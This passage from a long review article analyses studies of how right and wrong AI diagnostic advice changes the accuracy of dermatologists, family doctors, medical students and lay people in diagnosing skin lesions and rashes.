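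This loss is about twice the 6.3 points that the median rater in Vienna lost to altered predictions, even though a program's own errors tend to occur on lesions that are harder to diagnose. The comparison is rough because all eight doctors in Seoul were early in their training, while the Vienna raters included many specialists. The published abstract doesn't show whether the residents resisted the errors better than the interns, because it gives one figure for all the trainees.

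*Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by an overlapping team, shows in more detail how trainees changed their diagnoses. It included 285 patients at two Korean hospitals, and trainees saw the program's advice for 144 of them. Their accuracy on those 144 patients rose from 46.5% to 58.3%. They revised 41 leading diagnoses, of which 29 ended up right and 12 wrong. The before-and-after totals imply that all 12 had been right to begin with, so the trainees lost about two right answers for every five they gained.

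The trainees' accuracy improved overall, but they did not get better at finding cancer. The program's leading diagnosis was malignant for only 12 of the 23 cancers. The number of cancers the trainees identified went from 18 to 17, while the number of harmless lesions they identified rose from 107 to 114 out of 121. Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from looking at the photographs a second time. In a control group, trainees who only reviewed their photographs again went from 46.1% to 51.8%, and the final scores of the two groups did not differ significantly. The randomised trial is much better evidence that the program itself helped.

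### Specialists working with a program of equal skill

The residents in Seoul were about as accurate as the program and gained almost nothing from its advice. Advice can still help people who are at least as accurate as the program, and there is an example in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026), the review of eleven prospective studies that HealthDay summarised. Only one of the eleven studies, by Winkler and colleagues, gave usable figures for dermatologists who had AI advice.

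In that study, 22 dermatologists assessed 228 lesions, including 38 melanomas. Without advice they recognised 32 of the melanomas, and the program recognised 31. With advice the dermatologists recognised all 38. Their specificity rose as well, from 72.1% to 83.7%. (The review's abstract gives their sensitivity with AI as 91.9%, but the counts in its own chart show 100%. The 91.9% is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

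Two equally good judges can do better together than alone if they make different mistakes. If the advice accounts for the six extra melanomas, the program must have been right about all six. The seven melanomas it missed would then have been ones the dermatologists had already recognised, and they kept those diagnoses despite its advice. They could not have used the advice better, but 38 melanomas are few, and another group of dermatologists would probably not find every melanoma. The Seoul residents had no dermatoscope and much less training, so they may have been less able to tell which of the program's suggestions to accept.

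The review is of limited use for judging who gains most. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues combined dermatologists of all levels because only one study had separated experts from novices. In that study, Menzies and colleagues scored all clinicians without AI help. The experts recognised 34 of 55 melanomas, the better of two programs 28, and the novices 23.

### Ranking physicians against the best program

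The same order appears in a much larger comparison, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 652 physicians and three programs on cases drawn from a set of 1,117. Each case had an ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image and some patient history, and the researchers deliberately included rare and difficult tumours. In each round, a physician sorted 100 cases into nine categories.

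The best program, a version of Yan and colleagues' PanDerm, was right 72.2% of the time. Physicians with under three years of experience averaged 68.2%, those with three to ten years about matched the program, and those with more than ten years reached 74.2%. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* also reports 59.1% for physicians in their first year. The 68.2% presumably excludes them, because the average for all 652 physicians was 65.9%. An older neural network scored 56.7%, below every group of physicians.

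None of these physicians saw advice, so Anriot and colleagues did not measure gains. But their ranking shows why gains would shrink with experience. A first-year physician who copied PanDerm's answers would improve by about 13 points. One with slightly more experience would improve by 4 points, and an expert would lose 2 points. With the older network, even the first-year physician would do worse by copying.

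People rarely copy every answer, and they can do better than they would by copying if they accept advice selectively. In the reader study by Yan and colleagues, the gains from PanDerm shrank as competence rose, as expected from the ranking, but even the most competent clinicians gained. The three groups had only 11, 21 and 9 people. PanDerm was right more often on those test images (81%) than on the harder cases that Anriot and colleagues used, so gains in ordinary practice would probably be smaller.

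Yan and colleagues ran another experiment on 128 skin conditions, most of them not cancers. They recruited 20 dermatologists and dermatology trainees, along with 17 generalists, mainly family doctors and junior doctors. Each person gave three possible diagnoses per case, with and without PanDerm's help. With help, the share of cases in which those three included the correct diagnosis rose by 16.5 percentage points for the generalists and 10.3 for the dermatology group. The generalists also changed their diagnoses more often, in 28.6% of cases compared with 12.9%.

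The generalists may therefore have gained more partly because they had more errors to correct and partly because they were more willing to change their minds. With a worse program, that willingness would reduce their accuracy more. The two groups together still missed much of the possible benefit. Their average score on a four-point scale of diagnostic quality rose from 2.83 to 3.08, while PanDerm alone scored 3.6.

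The ranking also depends on the task. When Anriot and colleagues scored only the choice between benign and malignant, PanDerm correctly classified 94% of the benign lesions and the physicians 65%, but the most experienced physicians were best at recognising cancers. The ASCO Post gives 0.82 as the average of PanDerm's sensitivity and specificity, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%. A beginner who copied PanDerm would therefore raise few false alarms but miss about three cancers in ten.

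In McNulty (2026), *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, the researchers suggest that AI could be a "safety net" for novices and a second reader for tired or inattentive experts. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the senior researcher, Luc Thomas, argues for continuing to train physicians because they match the best program after about three years, the usual length of a dermatology residency. If the cases were like those in the test, a beginner who relied on the program would still get a wrong diagnosis for more than one lesion in four.

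### Wrong labels in routine use

In routine use, wrong labels can be far more common than that. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that a program called DERM assessed at a hospital dermatology department in north-west England. Family doctors had referred the patients urgently for suspected skin cancer. When DERM labelled a lesion benign, a dermatologist reviewed the images before anyone discharged the patient. For 711 other lesions, the patient went straight to a dermatologist in the clinic, who could see DERM's label.

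Clinicians took tissue from 318 of these 711 lesions. DERM's label matched the exact tissue diagnosis in 91 cases, or 28.6%. The clinic dermatologists were exactly right in 61.6% of cases, and the referring family doctors in 22.5%. If any diagnosis from the correct family of lesions counts as right, DERM was right about half the time and the dermatologists three-quarters of the time.

The 28.6% means that when dermatologists faced a lesion worrying enough to biopsy, the DERM label on their screen was wrong in about seven cases out of ten. It is not DERM's accuracy over all 1,230 lesions, because it leaves out those that DERM considered benign and those that the dermatologist saw no reason to sample.

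Much of this is deliberate. Suppose a program calculates a 95% chance that a lesion is a mole and a 5% chance that it is a melanoma. It should display "mole" if its designers want it to be right as often as possible, but "melanoma" if they want it to miss as few cancers as possible. Over twenty such lesions, the cautious label would be wrong nineteen times and catch the one melanoma. Earnshaw and colleagues use the same percentages to explain DERM's results, and note that each hospital trust can choose how cautious the program should be. They also suspect that photographs from routine clinics are poorer than those used to train DERM.

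Most of DERM's errors were therefore false alarms. Among 353 lesions with a tissue result, it had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%, which means it labelled about 160 harmless lesions as cancer and 7 cancers as something else. One of the seven was an invasive melanoma that DERM labelled an actinic keratosis. The specificity would probably be higher across all referrals, because the harmless lesions in this sample had looked suspicious enough for a dermatologist to biopsy.

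A clinician who follows a wrong label from such a system will usually do an unnecessary biopsy and only occasionally miss a cancer. An experiment doesn't reproduce this pattern if the experimenters alter the predictions by picking a wrong diagnosis at random.

The dermatologists did not follow DERM every time. They gave the exact diagnosis for 196 lesions and DERM did so for 91, so the dermatologist was right and the label wrong on at least 105 lesions. But Earnshaw and colleagues had no comparison group of dermatologists who worked without the label, so we can't tell from their data how many of the dermatologists' errors were caused by a wrong label.

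To reduce that risk, they propose that DERM display only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign". This would remove many errors about the exact type of lesion. It would do little about false alarms, because the specificity of 21% already counts a label as wrong only if it mistakes a harmless lesion for a cancer.

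## Dermatologists given right and wrong advice: the 2025 German study

Küper and colleagues measured the effect of wrong AI advice directly, by controlling which advice was wrong and recording the first and final judgements of 223 dermatologists in Germany. The dermatologists seldom followed the advice, whether it was right or wrong. It raised their accuracy by about one percentage point, although it was right far more often than they were.

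### The experiment

Küper and colleagues recruited most of the participants in summer 2023 with a single email to members of the Professional Association of German Dermatologists. The volunteers had between 0 and 50 years of experience in dermatology, averaging 15.5. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions, with no patient history, on a slider that ran from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). A suggestion then appeared on the scale beside their own answer, and they could move the slider again.

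The researchers made the suggestions themselves to simulate a program. The suggestions were right for 19 lesions and wrong for the other 5, which the researchers had picked at random. Each suggestion was 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so "malignant" appeared as a number between 75 and 85. Participants knew that the advice was about 80% accurate, whereas the Vienna raters had not known how accurate theirs was. Participants did not learn which suggestions were wrong until the end.

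An answer counted as correct only if it was 61 or higher for a malignant lesion, or 40 or lower for a harmless one. Answers from 41 to 60 therefore always counted as wrong.

### What the advice changed

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 4,237 | 1,115 |
| Correct at first | 2,853 (67.3%) | 569 (51.0%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 139 | 3 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6 | 82 |
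| Correct at the end | 2,986 (70.5%) | 490 (43.9%) |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 percentage points with right advice and fell by 7 with wrong advice. Right advice was nearly four times as common, so overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. At these rates, advice would have to be right about 69% of the time to leave overall accuracy unchanged. Individual dermatologists ended up with anywhere from two fewer correct answers to four more.

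In 1,384 judgements the dermatologist was wrong at first and the advice was right. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 of these, a relative AI reliance of 10.04%. In 569 judgements they were right at first and the advice was wrong, and they kept their answer in 487, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. So the advice corrected 139 errors and cost 82 correct answers. The difference is 57 out of 5,352 judgements, or about one percentage point. (The exact net gain was 54, because in nine other cases people moved away from the advice, three times for the better and six times for the worse.)

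Most of the wrong final answers came from dermatologists ignoring correct advice. Of the 1,876 wrong final answers, 1,245 were cases where the dermatologist started with a wrong answer and did not accept correct advice. Only 82 were cases where the dermatologist abandoned a right answer for wrong advice. In nearly all the rest, the dermatologist's first answer and the advice were both wrong. On average, each dermatologist passed up between five and six useful corrections and abandoned fewer than 0.5 right answers because of wrong advice.

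Copying every suggestion would have given the dermatologists an accuracy of 79%. When only the dermatologist or only the advice was right, it was the advice 71% of the time, so even choosing between them by coin toss in those cases would have raised the dermatologists' accuracy by more than 7 points.

The strict scoring probably makes the advice look less influential than it was. Suppose a lesion is malignant, and a dermatologist starts at 30, sees a suggestion of 80 and moves to 55. That dermatologist has moved halfway to the advice but still counts as wrong. A colleague who starts at a correct 65 and sees a wrong suggestion of 20 only has to move five points to stop counting as correct. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have done little to validate the two reliance ratios across fields, and this example shows how much the ratios can depend on where the cut-offs lie.

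The dermatologists gave up 14.4% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but corrected only 10.0% of their wrong answers when it was right. Wrong advice seems more persuasive by this measure, but Küper and colleagues also calculated the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards a suggestion as a share of how far they could have moved. On average, people moved about a tenth of the way, and slightly further when the advice was right.

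The lesions with wrong advice were also harder. Before seeing any advice, dermatologists were right about only 51.0% of them, compared with 67.3% of the others. These figures would have been almost equal if each participant had received wrong advice on a separate random selection of lesions, so the researchers probably drew one set of five for everybody and happened to draw difficult ones. They acknowledge that random selection may have left the difficulty uneven. The 7-point loss was measured across many dermatologists but probably only five lesions with wrong advice, and a different five might have given a noticeably different figure.

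### Less reliance with experience, but no difference in gain

More experienced dermatologists trusted the program less and relied on it less, accepting less of its right advice and resisting more of its wrong advice. The effect seems small. Küper and colleagues estimate that lower trust accounts for a change of about 0.001 per year of experience in both the ratio for accepting right advice and the ratio for resisting wrong advice, or roughly 3 percentage points over thirty years. Experience also had some effect on reliance that was not explained by trust.

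Experience made no clear difference to how much the dermatologists improved. The 62 with up to five years of experience improved from 63.5% to 64.3%, and the 161 with more than five years improved from 64.1% to 65.2%. Given how much individual gains varied, the true difference between the groups' average gains is unlikely to be more than about two percentage points in either direction.

These two findings are compatible. A sceptical dermatologist misses some of the AI's corrections but also avoids some of its mistakes, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The average gain was also only one point, which left little room for any group to gain much more than another.

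Beginners gained most in the Vienna and Seoul experiments, where they also started with more errors. In the German study, the two groups began almost level, and years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy before or after the advice. All the participants also worked in dermatology, while many of the people who gained most in other studies were interns or generalists. The German result therefore doesn't refute the earlier ones, but it suggests that years of practice don't reliably predict which dermatologists will benefit.

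Küper and colleagues write that the greater self-reliance of experienced physicians contradicts the Vienna study. The contradiction is only partial, because Tschandl and colleagues reported that experts can be misled, and this remains true even if beginners are misled more easily.

### Trust and confidence

After using the program, participants rated how much they trusted it. Those who trusted it more accepted more of both the good and the bad advice. Trust explained only about 6% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 4% in relative self-reliance. The article gives 24% and 21%, but its test statistics imply the lower figures, and the printed ones appear to be unsquared correlations. People who generally trust technology also trusted this program more and accepted more of both kinds of advice. Enthusiasm for technology, a sense of mastery over it and enjoyment of hard thinking had no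 significant effect.

People gave their ratings afterwards, so the direction of cause is uncertain. A dermatologist may have trusted the program because they found its suggestions convincing.

Küper and colleagues measured confidence by the position of the slider, and counted a first answer in the outer fifth at either end as confident. Confident dermatologists were more accurate, followed the advice less, and kept more of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Confidence was not significantly linked to relative AI reliance. The researchers conclude that confidence in itself did no harm. Contrary to their expectation, it did not weaken the link between trust and reliance.

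Part of this pattern follows from the scale. Someone who starts at a correct 95 has to move 35 points to lose the right answer, while someone who starts at 65 has to move only five. Answers between 41 and 60 were also scored as unconfident and wrong, so the link between confidence and accuracy is partly built into the scoring.

The researchers suggest that explanations might persuade experienced physicians to reconsider their first answers. Explanations may well make people follow advice more often, but there is only weak evidence that they help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But they increased agreement with the AI by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases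 without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The earlier experiment with 37 dermatologists

Küper and colleagues based their task on an experiment by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* Its main part tested more than 1,100 online workers on everyday tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Everyone received the same advice for a given task, but some participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI and others from people. They used the advice more often when it was labelled as coming from the source they believed was better at the task. Once they had decided to use it, the label made little difference to how much they changed their answers.

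The researchers then recruited 37 practising dermatologists, 23 of them in the United States, with an average of 8.6 years' experience. The dermatologists looked at single images and indicated on a sliding scale whether they would biopsy the lesion. The advice came from a real neural network that was right about 83.3% of the lesions, so the researchers did not invent the errors.

The label made no visible difference to the dermatologists. Their accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.0% with advice labelled as AI, and from 67.9% to 74.2% with advice labelled as human. They changed their answers in just under 30% of cases under both labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that the "human" was an anonymous source, whereas a dermatologist would normally ask a colleague they know and trust. With so few participants, a modest effect of the label could also have gone undetected.

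Experience had a clearer effect. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to adjust their answers, but when they did, experience didn't significantly affect how far they moved. If the researchers scaled experience like the other continuous measures in their analysis, about nine more years of practice cut the odds of any adjustment by more than half. The German study found an effect in the same direction in a much larger group.

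The 37 dermatologists gained about six points, while the 223 in the German study gained only one. Harm from wrong advice explains little of this gap, because without it the German group would still have gained only about 2.5 points. The strict scoring may explain more, since it doesn't count shifts that stop in the middle of the scale. Another possible explanation is that the German participants had nearly twice as much experience on average. Neither study can separate these explanations.

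### Combining judgements without giving advice

If dermatologists ignore nine in ten useful corrections, it may be better to use a method that doesn't rely on them to accept advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested one, the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and a program judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

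Suppose that every person is right with probability *h* and the program with probability *m*, and that their mistakes are independent. The procedure can then reach the right answer in three ways:

- both the first person and the program are right: *h* × *m*
- the first person is right, the program is wrong and the second person is right: *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h*
- the first person is wrong, the program is right and the second person is right: (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h*

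With the German figures (*h* = 0.64 and *m* = 0.79), these come to 0.506, 0.086 and 0.182, which add up to an accuracy of about 77%. The same dermatologists reached 65% with advice. The estimate is optimistic because two dermatologists tend to misdiagnose the same difficult lesions.

The formula for ordinary advice is the same, except that the last factor in the second and third lines is how often the first person keeps a right answer (85.6% in Germany) or corrects a wrong one (10.0%), instead of the second person's accuracy. A second dermatologist who is right 64% of the time is worse than the first at rejecting wrong advice but far better at confirming right advice. Because right advice is much more common, using the second dermatologist raises overall accuracy.

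Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks ranging from medical images to fake videos. When the AI was right and disagreed with a person, people who received its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with it 71% of the time. Overall, the procedure was 4.5 points more accurate than giving advice.

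Two of the ten datasets concerned skin cancer. One came from the dermatologists in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues whose advice was labelled as coming from AI. For them, the procedure was 4.7 points more accurate than advice, with an uncertainty range from a 3-point loss to a 12-point gain. The other came from Chanda and colleagues, who had asked an international group of clinicians to tell melanomas from moles. Berger and colleagues used data from 109 clinicians in this dataset and found a gain of 3.3 points, with a range from 1.0 to 5.7. About a third of the lesions in each dataset needed a second clinician, so the extra accuracy requires more staff time.

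### When the combination fails

When the program was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice across the ten datasets. People who had answered correctly kept their answer 80% of the time when the program wrongly contradicted them, but a second person rejected the program's error only 47% of the time. Cases that the program gets wrong are often hard for people too, and the second person doesn't have the first person's correct answer to rely on. The procedure therefore raises average accuracy but protects less well against the program's errors. That tradeoff would stop being worthwhile if the program became much less accurate than expected.

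The combination also depends on people who can do the task. In one dataset, people who tried to identify fake hotel reviews without help were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Showing them the AI's answer and its accuracy rate worked better than the combination by 6 points, since a second person's guess added little. Berger and colleagues could rank people by skill in five datasets, and in those the combination did worse than advice when the second judge was weak. They suggest reserving the most skilled people for the second position, where they would see only the disputed cases.

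The procedure may not beat the program alone, even when it beats advice. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues applied it to six datasets, including two on skin cancer. On dermoscopic images it was 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, but the program alone did better than the procedure in all six datasets. According to their calculations, the procedure can beat both the program and the majority vote only when people and program are about equally accurate and tend to make different mistakes. Other ways of combining judgements may do better. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* describes a method by Felipe Yáñez and colleagues that gives more weight to more confident judgements. It can outperform both people and the AI, even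 on tasks where the AI is better than people.

Berger and colleagues simulated their procedure by pairing existing answers from people who did not know that their answers would settle disagreements. A dermatologist in a clinic who received only disputed lesions would soon realise that each one was difficult, and might take more care or call more of them malignant to be safe. A trial in a clinic would have to measure that effect and the delay while patients wait for the second opinion.

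## Family doctors, medical students and the public: three experiments

The dermatologists in the German study ignored most of the advice they received. Three other experiments tested people with less training in skin disease, including lay people, medical students and family doctors. Wrong advice led the lay people to give many fewer right answers, while it had almost no such effect on the family doctors. But the family doctors had a different and much harder task, so their training is only one possible reason for the difference.

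### Two tasks

Xu, Hu and colleagues ran two online experiments in 2024 and described them in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). A later version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department.

In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They first read a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. An AI program's advice was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. Both were real errors by the program, and this error rate was close to its usual one.

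In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears by itself), Lyme disease (an infection spread by ticks) or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer of white blood cells that can look like a rash). The task was therefore mostly about rashes, not skin cancer. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

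The advice to physicians and students was right about 79% of the time because Xu and colleagues chose which images to show. Without that selection, the program averaged 48% accuracy across the four main diseases, so the physicians saw far fewer errors than they would have in ordinary use.

The two tasks also differ in difficulty. A layperson who guessed had an even chance of being right, while the physicians' answer box offered 445 skin diseases. Xu and colleagues caution that the two experiments' results are not directly comparable.

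Each participant received the advice in one of four forms, chosen at random:

- a bare prediction, which was the diagnosis and the program's confidence in it
- the prediction with a heat map of the image areas that had most influenced it
- the prediction with three similar photographs that had the same diagnosis
- the prediction with a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model from OpenAI that can process images

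About half the participants made a first judgement before seeing the advice, and the rest saw the advice from the start. Before-and-after figures can therefore come only from the first group, which had roughly 80 lay people and 20 physicians for each form of advice.

### Lay people gained from right advice and lost more from wrong advice

The advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

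The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each form of advice. The last column shows the physicians' overall change in the other experiment, counting only the diagnosis they put first.

| Form of advice | Lay people, right advice | Lay people, wrong advice | Lay people, overall | Physicians, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
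| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

With every form of advice, lay people lost more percentage points of accuracy when it was wrong than they gained when it was right. Part of the difference comes from how often they were right without advice. If that was about 70% of the time on both sets of images, right advice could correct only 30 answers in a hundred, while wrong advice could spoil 70. On that assumption, bare predictions corrected a net 28% of the wrong answers and spoiled a net 21% of the right ones. With the language model's explanations, the shares were 44% and 30%. Lay people were therefore probably no more receptive to wrong advice than to right advice.

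The language model's explanations made both effects larger. They hardly changed the break-even accuracy, which works out at 63% for bare predictions and 61% for explained ones. By the same figures, explanations raise lay people's average accuracy more than bare predictions do when the program is right more than about 58% of the time. But when the program calls someone's melanoma a mole, a persuasive explanation makes that person less likely to doubt it.

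These comparisons between forms of advice are less certain than the overall pattern. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with the language model and 23.2 with bare predictions, a statistically significant difference. But neither the language model's extra gain from right advice nor its extra loss from wrong advice is significant by itself. Each person also saw only two wrong suggestions, so the figures for wrong advice come from far fewer answers than those for right advice.

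### How an explanation of a wrong answer misleads

Xu and colleagues describe a case in which the program mistook a dysplastic naevus, a harmless mole with an irregular appearance, for a melanoma. They sent the photograph and the wrong label to GPT-4V and asked it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person using the ABCDE rule, but did not ask whether the diagnosis was right. GPT-4V listed reasons that matched the mole's shape, colour and border to the signs of melanoma, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

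A lay person who checks that statement against the photograph will find it more or less true. The mole is irregular, which is probably why the program misclassified it. But irregular moles are often harmless, and the list included neither this fact nor any feature that counted against melanoma. Participants could confirm each observation but did not know enough to judge whether together they justified the diagnosis. The tutorial may have made this worse, since participants had just learned to associate these features with cancer.

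The explanations seem to have usually misled people in this way. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. They suggest that the text was persuasive because it took little effort to use. With a heat map, people have to work out why an area matters, and with similar photographs they have to compare them one by one, whereas a written explanation connects the features to the conclusion.

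Poor explanations persuaded people too. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the program was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained about 9 to 12 points more from the language model's text than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar photographs. Trusting a bad explanation helped them in these cases, but it would harm them when the program was wrong. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article on the study, the researchers add that vague or generic explanations convinced lay people more. When the advice was wrong, the language model's explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

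The instructions to GPT-4V probably contributed to the problem. Xu and colleagues told it to be as brief as possible, list only reasons and add nothing else, and they acknowledge that this may have made its tone more confident. A model that also had to list the evidence against a diagnosis might mislead fewer people, but they didn't test one.

### Physicians and students on the harder task

The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases before they saw any advice and in 33% after. The share of cases in which any of their three diagnoses was right rose much more, from 16.1% to 59.6%.

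Wrong advice changed the accuracy of physicians' leading diagnoses by no more than about two percentage points in any of the four forms of advice, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice because they rely on their own expertise. That may be true, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong advice to change.

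The answer form also protected the physicians' scores. A lay person who accepted a wrong suggestion had to change "mole" to "melanoma" or the reverse, but a physician could list it second or third and keep the same leading diagnosis. The physicians evidently did this often with correct advice, because their three-diagnosis score rose twice as much as their score for the leading diagnosis. If they treated wrong advice the same way, they could often have taken it seriously without losing a point. In a clinic, a wrong disease in second place might still lead to an unnecessary test or treatment.

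The medical students are a better comparison for the physicians than the lay people are, because the students and physicians did the same task. Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the program more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. To measure this, they labelled participants "deferential" if they were right only on images where the program was also right. After adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of skin disease, the proportion of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (confidence interval 0.4 to 13). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

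This measure does not separate following bad advice from not knowing the answer. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of missing both images with wrong advice, and so being counted as deferential, even without seeing the advice. Physicians may therefore have scored better than students just because they recognised a few more of the diseases. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people had been less accurate before they saw the advice. Among lay people, the deferential group's first judgements were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the rest, but some of that gap results from how the study defined deference.

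Columbia DBMI says physicians' resilience increased directly with clinical experience, but the preprint's estimates don't show a steady increase. Compared with people who had one to three years of medical experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16 percentage points less likely to be deferential, but those with more than 20 years differed by only 3 points, with a very wide margin of error. Performance on three short reasoning puzzles predicted deference more clearly. Each additional puzzle a physician or student solved was associated with a 4.4-point lower chance of being deferential.

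In Zewe's article, the lead author, Orson Xu, says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the program's explanation against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is a plausible account of how experts use advice in general, but it fits this experiment less well because the diagnosis the physicians had in mind was usually wrong. Their training may have helped more by letting them rule out a suggestion that did not fit the picture, which a doctor can often do without knowing the right answer.

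### Specialists and generalists with the same system

An earlier experiment avoided the problem of different tasks by giving dermatologists and family doctors the same images. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, along with smaller groups of dermatology residents and other doctors, from 39 countries. The images showed 46 diseases, most of them inflammatory. The researchers took the images from dermatology textbooks and other sources, according to MIT Media Lab's *doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease*.

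The doctors listed up to three diagnoses for each image and then saw one suggestion. They could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or leave the list unchanged. After each image they saw the correct answer, so they could learn over time how often the suggestions were right.

Groh and colleagues randomly assigned each doctor to a weaker or a stronger system. The weaker one was a real program that was right 47% of the time. The stronger one simulated a better future program. The researchers made it by replacing many of the real program's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%.

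Without help, the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 27% of the time and the primary care physicians' 14%. When all three of their diagnoses were counted, the figures were 38% and 19%. With support, accuracy rose by 33% among dermatologists and 69% among primary care physicians (The Hospitalist, 2024). These increases are relative to each group's starting accuracy, which exaggerates the difference between the groups' gains. Both groups gained about 9 percentage points if the increases refer to the leading diagnosis, or about 13 if they refer to all three.

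This differs from the skin cancer studies, in which generalists usually gained more points than specialists. One likely reason is that the rashes were hard for everyone. The dermatologists were wrong about most images, so they needed good suggestions as much as the family doctors did.

Both groups could have gained much more. Even the weaker system was right far more often than the dermatologists' leading diagnosis, so copying all its suggestions would have gained a dermatologist about 20 points and a family doctor about 33. A program can be wrong more than half the time here and still improve a doctor's average, because the doctor's own answer would usually have been wrong too. A wrong suggestion also did less damage if the doctor only added it to the list, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

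The support had one harmful side effect, which was to widen the gap in generalists' accuracy between light and dark skin. Without help, specialists and generalists were both about four points less accurate on dark skin. Xu and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the weaker system and suggest that physicians may be more likely to accept wrong suggestions on images they find difficult. But the weaker system was about equally accurate on all skin tones, so generalists must have used its advice less well on dark skin, either by accepting more of the wrong suggestions or by rejecting more of the right ones. In the newer experiment by Xu and colleagues, where the program was right 79% of the time, the gap among physicians narrowed from 4.6 points to 2.9, although a change this small could be due to chance.

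### Explanations for people who can check them

Of the forms of advice, the language model's explanations helped lay people most and physicians least. Physicians gained 17.7 points with them and 25.8 with bare predictions, but with only about 20 physicians per form of advice, the eight-point difference could be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, physicians who saw the explanations did about 3 points better than those who saw bare predictions. The confidence interval runs from 9 points worse to 15 points better, so it is too early to conclude that fluent explanations don't mislead family doctors.

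The explanations may also have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. Without advice, physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to how often they were right, but with the language model's explanations the correlation was 0.49. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about the case, but did not measure how hard anyone thought.

Dermatologists gained slightly from a different kind of explanation. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles. The dermatologists first saw only the AI's predictions. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with explanations that named a recognised feature of melanoma or moles and outlined it on the image. The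 average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, equivalent to less than half an image out of 16 per person. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

These explanations were more closely connected to the prediction than GPT-4V's. Chanda and colleagues had trained their program to detect the features that dermatologists use, and it displayed the feature it detected with the highest confidence. GPT-4V received a diagnosis from a separate program and then generated reasons for it. When a program outlines a supposed sign of melanoma, a dermatologist can check whether the sign is there and has grounds to doubt the diagnosis if it isn't.

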